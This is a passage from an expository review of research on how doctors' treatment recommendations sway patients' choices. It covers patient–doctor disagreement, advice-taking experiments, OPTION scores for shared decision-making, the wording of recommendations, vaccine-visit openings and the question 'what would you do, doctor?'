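Patients can also avoid a recommendation by changing doctors. Jiang, Stillson and colleagues (2017), in *How Men with Prostate Cancer Choose Specialists*, interviewed 47 men in the Philadelphia area. About a quarter relied entirely on referrals from their doctors, but nine of the ten most active men chose a different specialist than their first urologist had suggested. One man's urologist mentioned three forms of treatment but, as the man remembered it, "really only suggested surgery". He got two more opinions and then had surgery at another hospital. A researcher who looked only at the final consultation would record agreement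 and miss the earlier disagreement. The choice of specialist matters because urologists and radiation oncologists tend to recommend the treatment they provide.

Disagreement is common when researchers ask doctors and patients separately. Graus, Broekman and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world implementation of a decision aid for treatment decisions*, studied people with metastatic pancreatic cancer at ten Dutch centres who had to choose between chemotherapy, which might lengthen their lives but can be very hard on them, and care aimed only at comfort. Most had several days to think before deciding. Among those who recorded a preference in an online decision aid, 37 percent differed from their doctor. If patients who disagree this often still almost always get the treatment their doctor recommended, then many patients or doctors must have changed their minds, or some patients must have given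 way.

### Veterans who got the depression treatment they wanted

Patients' preferences seem to have counted for more in the treatment of depression. Leung, Ziobrowski and colleagues (2021), in *Are Veterans Getting Their Preferred Depression Treatment?*, surveyed 2,582 American veterans who were starting treatment. The veterans rated their willingness to try medication and psychotherapy from 0 to 10. The researchers counted a mismatch when a veteran did not receive a treatment they had rated 7 or higher, or received one they had rated 3 or lower. They found a mismatch over medication for 23.7 percent of the veterans and over psychotherapy for 21.6 percent.

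The two figures are similar, but only the medication figure shows a clear link between what patients wanted and what they received. About 52 percent of the veterans wanted medication, 31 percent did not, and half of all patients received it. If the clinics had given medication to the same share of patients at random, the mismatch would have been about 41 percent. The actual figure was much lower. For psychotherapy, random allocation would have produced a mismatch of about 23 percent, barely more than the actual figure. Most patients wanted psychotherapy, and most got a referral regardless of their stated preference.

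The contrast may partly reflect how the researchers defined receiving a treatment. Medication counted only if the patient collected it or the pharmacy posted it, so a reluctant patient could often avoid medication by not collecting it. Psychotherapy counted once the clinic completed a referral, even if the patient never attended a session.

The veterans also answered the survey after a clinic visit, so talking to the doctor could already have changed what they wanted. Leung and colleagues did not record what the doctors had recommended, so these results don't directly contradict those from the prostate clinics. They do show that patients' treatment can match their wishes much more closely than it did there. In *Effect of an in-consult patient decision aid on decisional quality and involvement*, a trial with hip and knee arthritis patients, the treatment chosen likewise did not match the patient's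 preference in roughly 26 to 30 percent of cases.

### Overruling the doctor at home

Patients who agree to tablets or weekly therapy can change their minds without telling anyone. Of the veterans who received antidepressants, only 36.1 percent had at least 60 days' supply during the first 84 days. Of those referred for psychotherapy, 44.7 percent attended at least three sessions in the same period.

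Stopping treatment can be a way of refusing advice that was hard to refuse face to face. The psychotherapy figures fit that idea. Among the patients who had most wanted psychotherapy, 50 percent attended three sessions, compared with 23 percent of those who had been completely unwilling, although the second group had only 31 people. The pattern was weaker for medication, which 41 percent of the most willing patients and 29 percent of the least willing kept taking. After adjustment, that difference could be due to chance. People also stop taking antidepressants because they have side effects, forget, or feel better, and none of these reasons implies that they disagreed with the doctor's original advice.

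Jin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Association of geriatric assessment with multidisciplinary treatment recommendations and treatment concordance*, followed 211 breast cancer patients aged 60 or over in Shanghai. Of those whose doctors recommended further treatment after surgery, 82.1 percent followed all of it. The rate was 92.6 percent for hormone treatment, 89.2 percent for radiotherapy and 76.4 percent for chemotherapy. The researchers counted any failure to start, change of drug or dose, or early stop as a departure from the advice, but they did not systematically record the reasons. Some of the patients who did not follow the chemotherapy advice may have decided against it, while others may have wanted to continue but been too ill.

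## Experiments that change the recommendation and watch the choice

At the prostate clinics, the tumour may have influenced both the urologist's recommendation and the patient's choice. An experimenter can avoid this problem by deciding what the doctor recommends. The most telling method is to record what each person wants, recommend the opposite, and count how many switch. Recommending what a person already wants reveals little, because they would probably make the same choice whether or not they listened to the advice.

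Changing the recommendation for an experiment would be hard to justify when patients are facing a real operation, so researchers have asked people to make imaginary decisions.

### Advice against the healthier option

Gurmankin, Baron and colleagues (2002), in *The Role of Physicians' Recommendations in Medical Treatment Decisions*, gave 102 volunteers a web questionnaire with medical scenarios in which one choice was obviously best for the patient's health. The doctor in each scenario recommended that choice, recommended against it, or gave no recommendation. Recommendations against the healthier option still moved volunteers away from the choice they made without advice.

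These decisions weren't preference-sensitive, so the volunteers had good grounds for rejecting the bad advice, but some followed it anyway. They weren't necessarily gullible, since a volunteer could reasonably have thought that a doctor who advised against an apparently obvious treatment might have noticed something the patient had missed.

### Patients who wanted the other drug

German researchers ran the contrary-advice test on hospital patients, 102 with schizophrenia and 101 with multiple sclerosis. The patients imagined choosing between two drugs and said which they preferred. Each then received a made-up recommendation from a clinician for the other drug and chose again. About 48 percent of the patients with schizophrenia and 26 percent of those with multiple sclerosis switched to the recommended drug. In both groups, the patients who switched were less satisfied with their decision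 than those who did not.

So about half of the first group and three quarters of the second kept their original choice. Because every patient received contrary advice, we cannot know how many would have changed their minds simply because they were asked twice. The advice probably had a little less influence than these figures suggest.

Suppose half of a doctor's patients already want what she recommends and all of them go ahead with it. If 48 percent of the others switch to her recommendation, concordance is 74 percent, and if 26 percent switch, it is 63 percent. To reach the 85 percent seen at the veterans' prostate clinics, 70 percent would have to switch. Either the men at those clinics were easier to sway than the German patients, or more than half of them agreed with their urologist from the start.

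The lower satisfaction suggests that some patients gave in without being convinced. But patients who were torn between the drugs from the start might be both more likely to switch and less happy with either choice.

### Early and late advice

In models of shared decision-making, doctors are usually supposed to hold back their recommendation until the patient has worked out what he prefers, because hearing it earlier might keep him from forming a preference of his own. Hamann, Kissling and Mendel (2016), in *Does it matter whether physicians' recommendations are given early or late*, tested this on 208 psychiatric inpatients in Germany who had schizophrenia or a closely related disorder and were about to go home.

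The patients read about two invented antipsychotic drugs that worked equally well and differed only in side effects, such as tiredness or a dry mouth. The researchers had designed drug A to be less attractive. One group chose from the descriptions alone. A second group also read a note before choosing that their physician recommended drug A. The third group chose first, then read the same note and chose again.

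Forty-two percent of the patients who received no advice chose drug A, compared with 51 percent of those who received advice early and 71 percent of those who received it late. The difference between no advice and early advice could be chance, but the difference between early and late advice probably isn't. In the late group, 27 of the 47 patients who had initially chosen drug B (57 percent) switched.

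This was the opposite of what the researchers expected. They suggest that the most recent information may have carried the most weight, or that advice seemed more authoritative when it came after the patient had already chosen. Patients may also have taken the advice as a correction, because they were told that their doctor recommended the other drug and then asked again what they wanted.

Hamann and colleagues conclude that late advice could undo the whole process of sharing a decision "in just a few seconds". This is a fair warning about advice that ignores what the patient has just said, but they tested no other kind of late advice. A doctor who waits can also fit her recommendation to the patient's answer, and such advice may not undo the shared process.

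Patients who switched rated their doctor's advice more helpful than patients who kept drug B did (5.7 against 4.6 out of 7). They also tended to feel that it had limited their freedom more (3.9 against 3.0), although that difference could be due to chance. Overall satisfaction was about the same whether patients had received early advice, late advice or none, unlike in the earlier German experiment.

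The experiment had some weaknesses. The researchers had used a pretest with only 15 patients to find a drug that about 20 percent would choose, but 42 percent chose it without any advice. They allocated patients by shuffling the questionnaires rather than by strict randomisation, and a researcher sat with each patient. Almost a quarter of the patients had not entered hospital voluntarily and may have learned not to expect much say in their treatment. Nobody has explained why patients with multiple sclerosis switched so much less often than those with schizophrenia, so none of these figures is a reliable general rate for patients.

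### A torn knee ligament

Meinhardt, Eggeling and colleagues (2020), in *The impact of a physician's recommendation and gender on informed decision making*, used a decision that young, healthy people could more easily imagine facing. Their 201 participants, nearly all students at the University of Tübingen, pretended to have torn a ligament in the knee. Surgery and physiotherapy were equally successful treatments. The participants rated their preference from 1 (surgery) to 7 (physiotherapy), listened to a recorded doctor, and rated it again. The doctor explained both treatments, told them that the decision should depend only on their own preference, and ended by recommending one of the two.

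Before the recording, the groups had similar preferences. Afterwards, the average preference score was 3.51 among those who heard the doctor recommend surgery and 5.64 among those who heard physiotherapy recommended. The doctor's gender made no difference. Telling participants that the choice was theirs evidently didn't stop them from following the doctor's recommendation.

Their opinions of the treatments changed too. Participants whose doctor recommended surgery thought better of surgery than the others did, and the same was true of physiotherapy. They answered an online questionnaire, with no doctor to disappoint, so they were probably not just being polite, and many seem to have been persuaded.

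When Meinhardt and colleagues asked for the main reason behind each decision, 30 percent of the participants named the recommendation and 38 percent named the information they had heard in the consultation. But everyone heard the same information about the treatments, so it can't explain why the two groups chose so differently. Some participants probably thought they were responding to the facts when the recommendation had changed how they weighed them.

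The participants were more certain of and more satisfied with their decision when the doctor recommended the treatment they had already favoured. The researchers left out anyone who misremembered the recommendation, which may have made the recommendation's effect look larger than it would be among real patients, some of whom forget or mishear what the doctor said.

A 2019 experiment used the same injury with 194 laypeople, some of whom heard no recommendation. Recommendations again changed people's preferences and their attitudes to both treatments. But certainty and satisfaction rose after the consultation whether or not the doctor had recommended anything. One argument for doctors making recommendations at all is that patients feel lost without them. These participants did not seem to, though their injury was hypothetical.

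### When the doctor only hints

Doctors often show what they favour without formally recommending it. Pieterse, Brandes and colleagues (2021), in *Fostering Patient Choice Awareness and Presenting Treatment Options Neutrally*, made videos of a doctor describing two treatments for rheumatic disease, cancer or kidney disease. In some versions he added that he had "very good experiences" with one of them and that patients like this one did well on it. The researchers showed one video each to 324 people with one of these illnesses and 360 without, and asked them to imagine being the patient.

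The viewers then rated their preference from 0, for the treatment the doctor favoured in some videos, to 10, for the other. The average was 5.3 when he seemed neutral and 4.7 when he showed his preference. The shift was small, but the viewers do not seem to have felt any pressure. They expected about as much room to take part in the decision when he showed his preference (5.0) as when he seemed neutral (5.1). A patient's sense of being involved is therefore a poor guide to whether the doctor steered him.

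In the same experiment, 88 percent of participants said that a doctor's preference would influence theirs at least to some extent, and 81 percent said they would appreciate this influence. But the amount of influence participants expected had no detectable relation to the treatment they preferred.

In some videos, the doctor also told viewers explicitly that they had a choice and that their views mattered. Viewers who heard this expected only slightly more room for involvement, rating it 5.2 out of 7 rather than 5.0. Pieterse and colleagues point out that the other videos also presented two suitable treatments, so viewers could already tell they had a choice.

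### People who give advice too little weight

Psychologists who study advice outside medicine have found something that looks like the opposite. People usually stick too closely to their own opinions. In a typical experiment, a participant estimates a number, sees somebody else's estimate, and can then revise his own. The weight of advice is the share of the distance that he moves:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

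The weight of advice measures how far a person moves from his first estimate toward the advisor's. A weight of 0 means that he ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means that he adopted it completely. In *Receiving Other People's Advice*, Yaniv (2004) gives the example of a student who guesses that the Suez Canal opened in 1905 and learns that an advisor guessed 1830. If the student then settles on 1885, he has moved 20 of the 75 years toward the advice, so the weight is 0.27.

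That was also the average weight when 30 students answered 15 such questions, with a bonus for accuracy. All but two of them gave the advice less than half the weight on average. Averaging two independent guesses tends to reduce error, so a weight of around 0.5 is sensible if the adviser is likely to know about as much as you do. In the canal example, averaging the two guesses would give 1867 or 1868, and the canal opened in 1869, though one question doesn't prove the rule.

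*Advice Taking in Decision Making* (Yaniv and Kleinberger, 2000) calls this habit egocentric discounting. Yaniv thinks it arises because people know the reasons for their own opinion but not those behind the adviser's.

*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 datasets from such experiments, covering 17,296 people, and found a somewhat higher average weight of 0.39. The true figure may be lower, because some studies with low weights appear never to have been published.

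### Why the two sets of results may agree

The contrast is smaller than it looks, because the two kinds of experiment measure influence differently. Somebody estimating a date can move part of the way towards the advice. Helmer, Ventura and colleagues analysed more than 100,000 responses from 49 studies in *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, and found that people most often compromised and fairly rarely adopted the advice completely. A patient choosing between two drugs can only switch or stay, so a modest amount of influence can be enough to change his choice.

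An invented example shows how this could work. Each patient's view of the doctor's drug has a score from 0 (firmly against) to 10 (firmly in favour), with 5 meaning undecided, and patients who initially reject the drug start between 0 and 5. A patient who gives the doctor's advice a weight of 0.32 moves 32 percent of the way from his own score to 10. One who starts at 3 ends up at 5.2 and switches, while one who starts at 2 ends up at 4.6 and doesn't. If their starting scores are evenly spread between 0 and 5, 47 percent of these patients switch.

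That is almost exactly the share of patients with schizophrenia who switched in the first German experiment. By the same calculation, the multiple sclerosis patients gave the advice a weight of about 0.2, and the patients who received late advice gave it about 0.36. All these weights are below the laboratory average of 0.39. The real weights depend on how strongly the patients felt, which nobody measured. But the switching rates alone don't show that patients give a doctor's advice more weight than students give a stranger's guess.

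The knee experiment needs fewer assumptions, because participants could move part of the way towards the recommendation. If a recommendation for surgery counts as a 1 and one for physiotherapy as a 7, the recommendations were 6 points apart. The groups ended up 2.13 points apart, so the weight is about 0.36. It would be higher if participants thought the doctor only mildly favoured the treatment. The same method gives a weight of about 0.11 for the hint in the videos.

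### What could give a doctor more influence

Deference may be greater in a consulting room, partly because the doctor knows far more than the patient. In the experiments that Bailey and colleagues reviewed, people gave a weight of 0.48 to advisers who seemed to offer high-quality advice, compared with 0.37 for advisers described neutrally and 0.32 for those who seemed poor. Yaniv found that students who knew more about a subject discounted advice more heavily, which suggests that people who know little rely on it more. Most patients know little about their treatments, although they know more than the doctor about what they value.

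Many patients also have no firm view of their own. In *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions*, Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2011) asked 67 students to estimate the calories in various foods. Some made their own estimate, saw five other people's, and then gave a final answer. They kept their original estimate 52.5 percent of the time. The others saw six people's estimates but not the name of the food, so they could not form their own opinion. They chose the first estimate in the list only 12.3 percent of the time, and their answers were more accurate, though they felt less confident in them.

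In a second experiment, students who knew the name of the food again did worse than those who didn't, even though nobody had asked them for an estimate beforehand. Having some grounds for an opinion, stated or not, seems to have held them back. This may help explain the surprising result with late advice. The psychiatric patients had stated a preference between two unfamiliar drugs after reading a brief description, and they may have had little reason to defend it.

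The evidence is less clear on how people treat advice about matters of taste. Bailey and colleagues found that people gave neutral advisers a weight of 0.55 on subjective or uncertain questions, against 0.35 on questions with a definite answer. But many of the uncertain questions involved things like sales forecasts, which have little to do with personal values. Bailey and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people took less advice on a question of personal taste than on a difficult factual one. A treatment decision usually involves both kinds of question, and a patient who hears only "I recommend surgery" can't easily tell which part of the recommendation rests on the doctor's expertise.

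Refusing a doctor can also be socially awkward. It costs nothing to ignore advisor K, who is only a letter on a screen.

### How a real consultation differs

The participants in these experiments did not have to live with their choices, which could have affected the results in either direction. People with nothing at stake may follow a recommendation to avoid thinking the decision through. They may also find it easier to reject, because they are not frightened by a diagnosis and so have less reason to want someone else to take charge.

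Neither the students with imaginary knee injuries nor the people who watched the videos had ever met their doctor. For the 208 psychiatric patients, the note referred to their own physician, whom most of them trusted, but he wasn't in the room and they couldn't ask why he recommended drug A. In a real consultation, a patient who dislikes the recommendation can say so, and the doctor can then defend it or change it. This would help some patients resist, but others would find it harder to disagree with a doctor sitting in front of them.

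Patients may have switched because the advice carried real information, and this is the hardest explanation to rule out. The two antipsychotics were equally effective on average, but a patient could reasonably assume that his own doctor had a reason to think drug A would suit him better. Meinhardt and colleagues raise the same possibility and suggest that doctors should explain the reasons for their recommendations. Switching would then be a sensible response to what the doctor seemed to know, even if she had recommended the drug without knowing which side effects he minded most. An experimenter could test this by telling some patients that the doctor knew what they valued and others that she didn't. If the second group switched just as often, trust in the doctor's knowledge of their values could not explain the switching.

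## What recordings of real consultations show

Advice can fit a patient's values only if the doctor finds out what they are. To see whether doctors do this, researchers record real consultations and ask trained observers to score them. The observers usually use OPTION (Observing Patient Involvement in Decision Making), a scale from 0 to 100 that measures how far a clinician involves the patient in a decision. Elwyn, who later led work on the three-talk model, developed it with colleagues in the early 2000s.

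### How observers score a consultation

The original version, OPTION-12, has twelve items. Four cover whether the clinician points out that there is a decision to make, explains that there is more than one way to deal with the problem, lists the options, and goes through their pros and cons. Another four cover whether the clinician asks the patient what he expects, what he fears, how he likes to receive information, and how involved he wants to be. The last four cover whether the clinician checks that the patient has understood, invites questions, signals that it is time to decide, and arranges to review the decision later.

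Observers give each item a mark from 0 to 4. The *OPTION Rater Manual* (Elwyn, Edwards and colleagues, 2005) defines 0 as a behaviour that never appears, 1 as a minimal attempt, 2 as the minimum level of skill, 3 as good performance and 4 as very good performance. Researchers convert the total, which can reach 48, to a scale of 0 to 100. A clinician who showed only the minimum skill on every item would therefore score 50. If a consultation covers several problems, observers score the one where the clinician involved the patient most.

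OPTION-5, introduced in 2013, is shorter and puts more emphasis on the patient's preferences. Observers again score each item from 0 to 4, then multiply the total for the five items by five to get a score out of 100. *Observer OPTION 5 Manual* (Elwyn, Grande and Barr, 2018) gives sample phrases for each mark and recommends that two observers score separately. The observers practise on five consultations and compare notes until their agreement passes 0.6 on a statistical scale where 1 is perfect.

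Suppose the man with early prostate cancer sees a urologist who involves him a little. The table scores this invented consultation on OPTION-5.

| What the observer looks for | What the urologist does | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Making clear that there are options | She mentions that there are a couple of ways to treat this. | 1 |
| Promising to help him think it through | She doesn't. | 0 |
| Explaining the options | She describes all three, with their benefits and harms and how likely these are. | 2 |
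| Asking what he prefers | She asks, "What did you think?" | 1 |
| Using his preferences in the decision | He is afraid of the cancer but would hate to be incontinent. She replies that he seems happy with surgery, so they'll do that. | 1 |

She gets 5 marks out of 20, which is a score of 25 out of 100. If she had asked which of his two fears was worse, summed up his answer and checked that she had understood it, she might have earned 3 marks on each of the last two items and a score of 45. He might still have chosen surgery, so the score can nearly double even if the treatment stays the same.

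### Little change in twenty years

That invented score of 25 is close to what observers find in practice. Couët, Desroches and colleagues (2015), in *Assessments of the extent to which health-care providers involve patients*, reviewed 33 studies that used OPTION. Where nobody had tried to improve shared decision-making, the mean score was 23, just under one mark per item.

General practitioners did worse. In *To what extent do general practitioners involve patients in decision-making?*, Ubbink, Shamoun and colleagues (2025) found 21 studies of doctors with no training in shared decision-making. Their scores ranged from 1.5 to 57.2, with a median of 16, and only one study reported a score above 30.

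The largest review is a 2026 meta-analysis by Bresser, Duarte-Díaz and eleven others, covering 174 studies and almost 20,000 consultations. Without any intervention, the mean score was 25.1 on OPTION-12 and 31.8 on OPTION-5. Observers using OPTION-5 can credit a doctor for responding well when the patient raises something, whereas OPTION-12 mostly counts what the doctor initiates, so the higher OPTION-5 figure is not a sign of progress. On OPTION-12, studies published since the 2015 review averaged 25.9 and earlier ones 22.8, a difference that could be due to chance. Public campaigns may not help much. Bresser and colleagues cite research on a Dutch national campaign, launched in 2021, that found no more shared decision-making afterwards than before.

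Scores rise when researchers intervene, for instance by training doctors, giving patients a list of questions to ask, or providing decision aids. In the 2026 meta-analysis, the mean scores after an intervention were 38.4 on OPTION-12 and 47.7 on OPTION-5. Those figures come largely from comparing different studies, so some of the increase may reflect which clinics took part. But Ubbink and colleagues pooled seven studies that had scores with and without an intervention and found a similar gain of 11.7 points (95 percent confidence interval 7.5 to 16.0).

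Even 47.7 works out at just under 2 marks per item, and a doctor gets 2 for using basic phrases. These averages are also very rough, because mean OPTION-5 scores ranged from 10.7 for skin conditions to 65.6 for respiratory ones. More than a third of the studies didn't report enough figures to be included in the meta-analysis.

### Which consultations score higher

Doctors often say they have no time to share decisions, and longer consultations do tend to score higher on OPTION-5. After adjustment for the setting and the type of decision, ten extra minutes were associated with about 4.5 extra points. On OPTION-12, length was no longer associated with the score once Bresser and her colleagues adjusted for the setting. Hospital and other specialist care scored 9.7 points higher than primary care. Ubbink and colleagues, who studied only general practitioners, found no link between length and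 score.

Even where longer visits are linked to more shared decisions, the extra time may not be the cause, since a doctor who asks patients what they want could need longer to hear the answers. Training doctors to share decisions doesn't seem to lengthen visits much. In the six studies of general practitioners that measured visit length, the average went from 15.6 to 17.5 minutes, a difference that could be due to chance.

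Specialists may score higher because they see more decisions where the best option depends on the patient's preferences, while general practitioners often have to deal with several problems in one short visit. If so, part of the low average comes from decisions that leave the patient little to choose between. Asking a patient to come back in six months will score very low, and perhaps it should. Low scores are more worrying for decisions like the one about prostate cancer.

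The patient's background seems to matter less. In an analysis of 1,614 consultations that Bresser cites, most social and demographic characteristics were unrelated to how much clinicians involved the patient.

### What doctors and patients think happened

*Do consultants do what they say they do?* (Driever, Stiggelbout and Brand, 2022) compared doctors' descriptions of how they make decisions with recordings of consultations at a large Dutch hospital. Of 41 consultants from 18 specialties surveyed earlier, 16 said they usually shared decisions with patients, 11 said they usually informed patients and let them decide, and 14 said they mostly decided themselves. The researchers then used OPTION-5 to score the main decision in each of 727 consultations.

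The mean was 16.8. Consultants who said they shared decisions averaged 18.9, compared with 15.0 for those who said they decided themselves. Once the researchers took account of the fact that each consultant had supplied many of the visits, the consultants' own descriptions had no detectable relation to their scores. The average marks show what was missing:

| OPTION-5 item | Average mark out of 4 |
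|---|---|
| Making clear that there are options | 1.0 |
| Explaining the options | 0.9 |
| Asking what the patient prefers | 0.7 |
| Using the patient's preferences in the decision | 0.6 |
| Promising to help the patient think it through | 0.2 |

The consultants knew they were being filmed, so they probably did no better in their ordinary consultations. Driever and colleagues call them "unconsciously incompetent" at shared decision-making. This matters in a teaching hospital because junior doctors learn by watching consultants.

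That verdict may be a little harsh. The survey asked who usually makes the decision, while the observers scored particular things the consultant said. A consultant who always asks "Is that all right with you?" could sincerely believe that she shares decisions. Each consultant's scores also varied a lot between patients, so no description of a consultant's usual style could have predicted them well. Still, the 16 doctors who thought they shared decisions averaged less than one mark per item, which is hard to explain if they were doing much of what the term normally means.

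Patients also rated their consultations generously. In a companion paper, Driever, Stiggelbout and Brand (2022) asked the 781 patients how they had wanted to decide and how they thought the decision had been made. Fifty-eight percent had wanted to share the decision, and 43 percent thought they had. If patients considered 43 percent of the scored visits shared, those visits could have averaged at most about 39, even if every other visit had scored zero.

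Patients may be answering a different question from the observers. Someone whose doctor was friendly and who felt able to refuse might well say that they had decided together, even if the doctor never asked what the patient wanted.

### What the score leaves out

OPTION measures the clinician's behaviour, but a patient can have a lot of influence without the clinician's help. Although Elwyn and colleagues knew this, they chose to score the clinician because the clinician has more power and patients are unlikely to take part unless someone gives them the chance. They also state in their manual that who takes control of the decision "is not evaluated in this scale".

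Recordings show patients influencing decisions in ways that add little or nothing to the doctor's score for shared decision-making. *The Role of Health Care Communication in Treatment Outcomes* (Stivers and Tate, 2022) reviews studies of coughs, sore throats and similar infections. Doctors were more likely to prescribe antibiotics when a patient or parent named a possible bacterial illness, such as strep throat, than when they only described the symptoms. In a randomised trial, actors posing as patients with symptoms of mental illness visited doctors. Those who asked for medication, with or without naming a brand, were more likely to get a prescription or a referral than those who didn't ask.

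The opposite mistake is also possible. The doctor in the knee experiment would have earned several marks for explaining both treatments and letting the participants choose, even though the recommendation at the end swayed them.

A single recording may also miss part of the decision. A doctor who explained the options carefully last month probably won't do so again today. Two thirds of the Dutch consultations were follow-up visits. Elwyn and colleagues advise researchers to score every visit in which the same clinician and patient worked on the decision, and to use the highest score for each item. Without recordings of the other visits, the score is likely to be too low.

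More than a hundred instruments now measure shared decision-making, and none has consistently good evidence for every aspect of its quality. About two thirds of the OPTION studies in the 2026 meta-analysis reported how well different observers agreed, but only about one in ten reported whether the same observer would give the same marks twice. High agreement, such as the 0.94 between the two observers at the Dutch hospital, shows only that they applied the scoring rules in the same way, and those rules could still give marks for the wrong things.

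There is also no agreed threshold for a good enough score. Bresser and her colleagues don't know how large a difference patients would notice, or whether a higher score means a better decision. Researchers could test this by checking whether treatment depends more on patients' values when their doctors score 60 than when they score 10.

The low scores for asking about preferences are more convincing than the total score, because an observer can easily hear whether a doctor asked. They also match the recordings from the veterans' prostate clinics, where urologists seldom asked patients how much sex mattered to them.

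### How doctors word their recommendations

OPTION records whether a doctor presented a choice, but only roughly how she phrased it. Conversation analysts look at the phrasing itself. They transcribe recordings in great detail and study how one remark affects the next. Stivers and Tate describe five ways of recommending a treatment that researchers identified in American and British primary care. A doctor who thinks a patient should take tablets for heartburn might use any of them:

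- **Pronouncement:** "I'm going to start you on some tablets."
- **Suggestion:** "You could try some tablets."
- **Proposal:** "Let's try some tablets and see how you get on."
- **Offer:** "I can give you some tablets, if you'd like."
- **Assertion:** "There are tablets that work well for this."

Pronouncements are the most common of the five phrasings. The patient can refuse the tablets after any of them, but after a pronouncement he has to reverse something the doctor has presented as settled. After an offer, the next step depends on him. None of the five includes a question about what he wants before the doctor names a treatment.

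Patients resist the more open forms more often, perhaps partly because doctors choose those forms when they expect resistance. Barnes and Woods (2024), in *Communication in Primary Healthcare*, reviewed 177 such studies. According to research they describe, doctors tend to use the most authoritative wording for medicines that patients want or can easily take, and more open wording for difficult treatments. Cancer doctors likewise invite patients to take part in the first treatment decision, but mostly use pronouncements about follow-up care.

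In a Finnish study that Barnes and Woods discuss, primary care doctors seldom asked for the patient's view when recommending treatment. Some British doctors asked about preferences and worries beforehand, and could then adjust the recommendation to suit the answer.

Doctors and patients both expect the patient to answer a recommendation, whereas after a diagnosis the patient can nod or keep quiet and the doctor will carry on. If the patient doesn't say something like "okay" to a recommendation, doctors typically give more reasons, ask whether the plan sounds all right, or sometimes change it. A patient can therefore resist by staying silent. More active resistance, including questions and refusals, occurs in 10 to 22 percent of primary care visits and in as many as 40 percent of visits in children's neurology.

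### When a list of options is also advice

A doctor can list three treatments while ruling one out, arguing against another, or showing which one she prefers, even though listing the options looks like the fairest approach and earns marks on both versions of OPTION. Stivers and Tate report that neurologists and cancer doctors commonly do this. New cancer patients who still had standard treatments available usually heard a list in which one option was clearly better than the rest.

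Cancer doctors listed options without favouring one mainly when earlier treatments had failed and they had little left to recommend. A patient might therefore correctly take such a list as a sign that the outlook was poor.

A doctor who favours one treatment isn't always exerting undue influence, because that treatment may be better for almost everyone, and it would be odd for the doctor to hide that. Favouring one is a problem when the options are about equally good medically.

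### Two ways to bring up a child's vaccines

*The Architecture of Provider-Parent Vaccine Discussions at Health Supervision Visits* (Opel, Heritage, Taylor and colleagues, 2013) is the best-known study of how doctors open a decision. The researchers filmed 16 doctors and nurse practitioners conducting 111 routine check-ups of children aged 1 to 19 months in the Seattle area. They deliberately recruited many parents with doubts about vaccines, who made up half the sample.

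The researchers sorted the openings into two kinds. A presumptive opening assumed the child would have the vaccines, as in "Well, we have to do some shots". A participatory one gave the parent more room to decide, as in "What do you want to do about shots?" An opening that stated a plan and then added "Is that okay?" still counted as presumptive.

Clinicians raised the subject in 93 of the visits and used a presumptive opening in 74 percent of them. Parents resisted after 26 percent of the presumptive openings and 83 percent of the participatory ones. After adjustment for the parents' doubts and other differences, the odds of resistance were 17.5 times as high with a participatory opening. But the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.2 to 253.5, so the true effect could be quite small or very large.

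Clinicians used participatory openings with 41 percent of the doubtful parents and 11 percent of the others, perhaps because they remembered earlier arguments. But whether parents were doubtful can't fully explain the difference in resistance, because among doubtful parents alone, 30 percent resisted after a presumptive opening and 89 percent after a participatory one. Some of these parents may have been far more doubtful than others, though, and clinicians may have known which ones, so the degree of doubt may still contribute to the gap.

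Opel and colleagues' classification of the conversations makes the contrast look sharper than it was. They counted "You're still declining shots?" as a participatory opening, although a clinician who said this already knew the likely answer, and they counted the parent's agreement as resistance. They also counted it as resistance when a parent asked where a child could catch hepatitis B or remarked that it was a lot of shots, which a clinician who wanted to share the decision would hope to hear. They counted a parent who said nothing as accepting.

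The 83 percent includes parents who hesitated, mentioned an obstacle, or asked a question, as well as those who refused. About half of all the parents who resisted rejected some or all of the vaccines outright.

When parents resisted, half of the clinicians stood by their original recommendation, with remarks such as "He really needs these shots". Nine of the 19 parents whose clinicians did so then agreed straight away, including six of the eight without strong doubts but only three of the 11 with strong doubts.

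In a second paper on the same visits, *The Influence of Provider Communication Behaviors on Parental Vaccine Acceptance*, Opel, Mangione-Smith and colleagues (2015) found that parents were much less likely to have accepted every vaccine by the end of the conversation if the opening had been participatory. Fourteen parents resisted at first but ended up accepting everything, and none of them had begun with an outright refusal. Nearly all of their clinicians had persisted, which suggests that persistence mainly wins over people who are unsure.

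It also means that the opening words may be only partly responsible for the outcome. Clinicians who began presumptively were more likely to persist, and Opel and colleagues estimated that this persistence accounted for about half of the link between the opening and the final decision, though that estimate is very uncertain too.

Parents rated the visit higher after a participatory opening, so some of them seem to have noticed the difference and cared about it. The people who watched videos of a doctor hinting at his preference apparently did not, but a hint is easier to miss than a statement that your child is about to get shots.

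Most doctors would consider the presumptive opening justified here, because vaccination is the only medically recommended option and a refusal can put other children at risk. The American Academy of Pediatrics included presumptive language among its strategies in a March 2024 report, according to *Successful Interventions to Improve Pediatric Vaccine Uptake in Hesitant Cohorts*. But *Addressing vaccine hesitancy requires an ethically consistent health strategy* describes a reply by Leask and colleagues to Opel's work, which they argued misrepresented what participatory decision-making involves. They warned that encouraging parents to acquiesce could damage trust and eventually reduce vaccination.

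The medical case for presumptive wording doesn't apply to preference-sensitive decisions. A urologist who begins with "Well, we have to get that prostate out" is using presumptive wording with a man who has two other reasonable choices.

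## What happens when a patient asks "What would you do, doctor?"

Patients who can't decide often ask what the doctor would do in their place. They may hope to hear the doctor's real opinion rather than the official recommendation. But they could be asking which treatment is medically best, what the doctor would choose for herself, or what she would choose if she had their values.

Suppose the man with early prostate cancer asks his urologist what she would do. She thinks his cancer spreading would be three times as bad as lasting incontinence, while he thinks it would be 1.5 times as bad. The table uses invented numbers for 100 men and ignores all other outcomes. Each score is the number of men whose cancer spreads, multiplied by 3 (her ratio) or 1.5 (his), plus the number left incontinent. Lower scores are better.

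| Treatment | Cancer spreads | Lasting incontinence | Score with her values | Score with his values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery | 3 | 18 | 27 | 22.5 |
| Radiotherapy | 5 | 9 | 24 | 16.5 |
| Surveillance | 8 | 3 | 27 | 15 |

A cancer patient who asks his doctor what she would do could be asking three different questions. She might answer surgery if he wants to know which treatment controls the cancer best, radiotherapy if he wants to know what she would choose for herself, and surveillance if he wants to know what she would choose if she had his values. She could honestly give any of these answers, and he might not realise which question she had answered.

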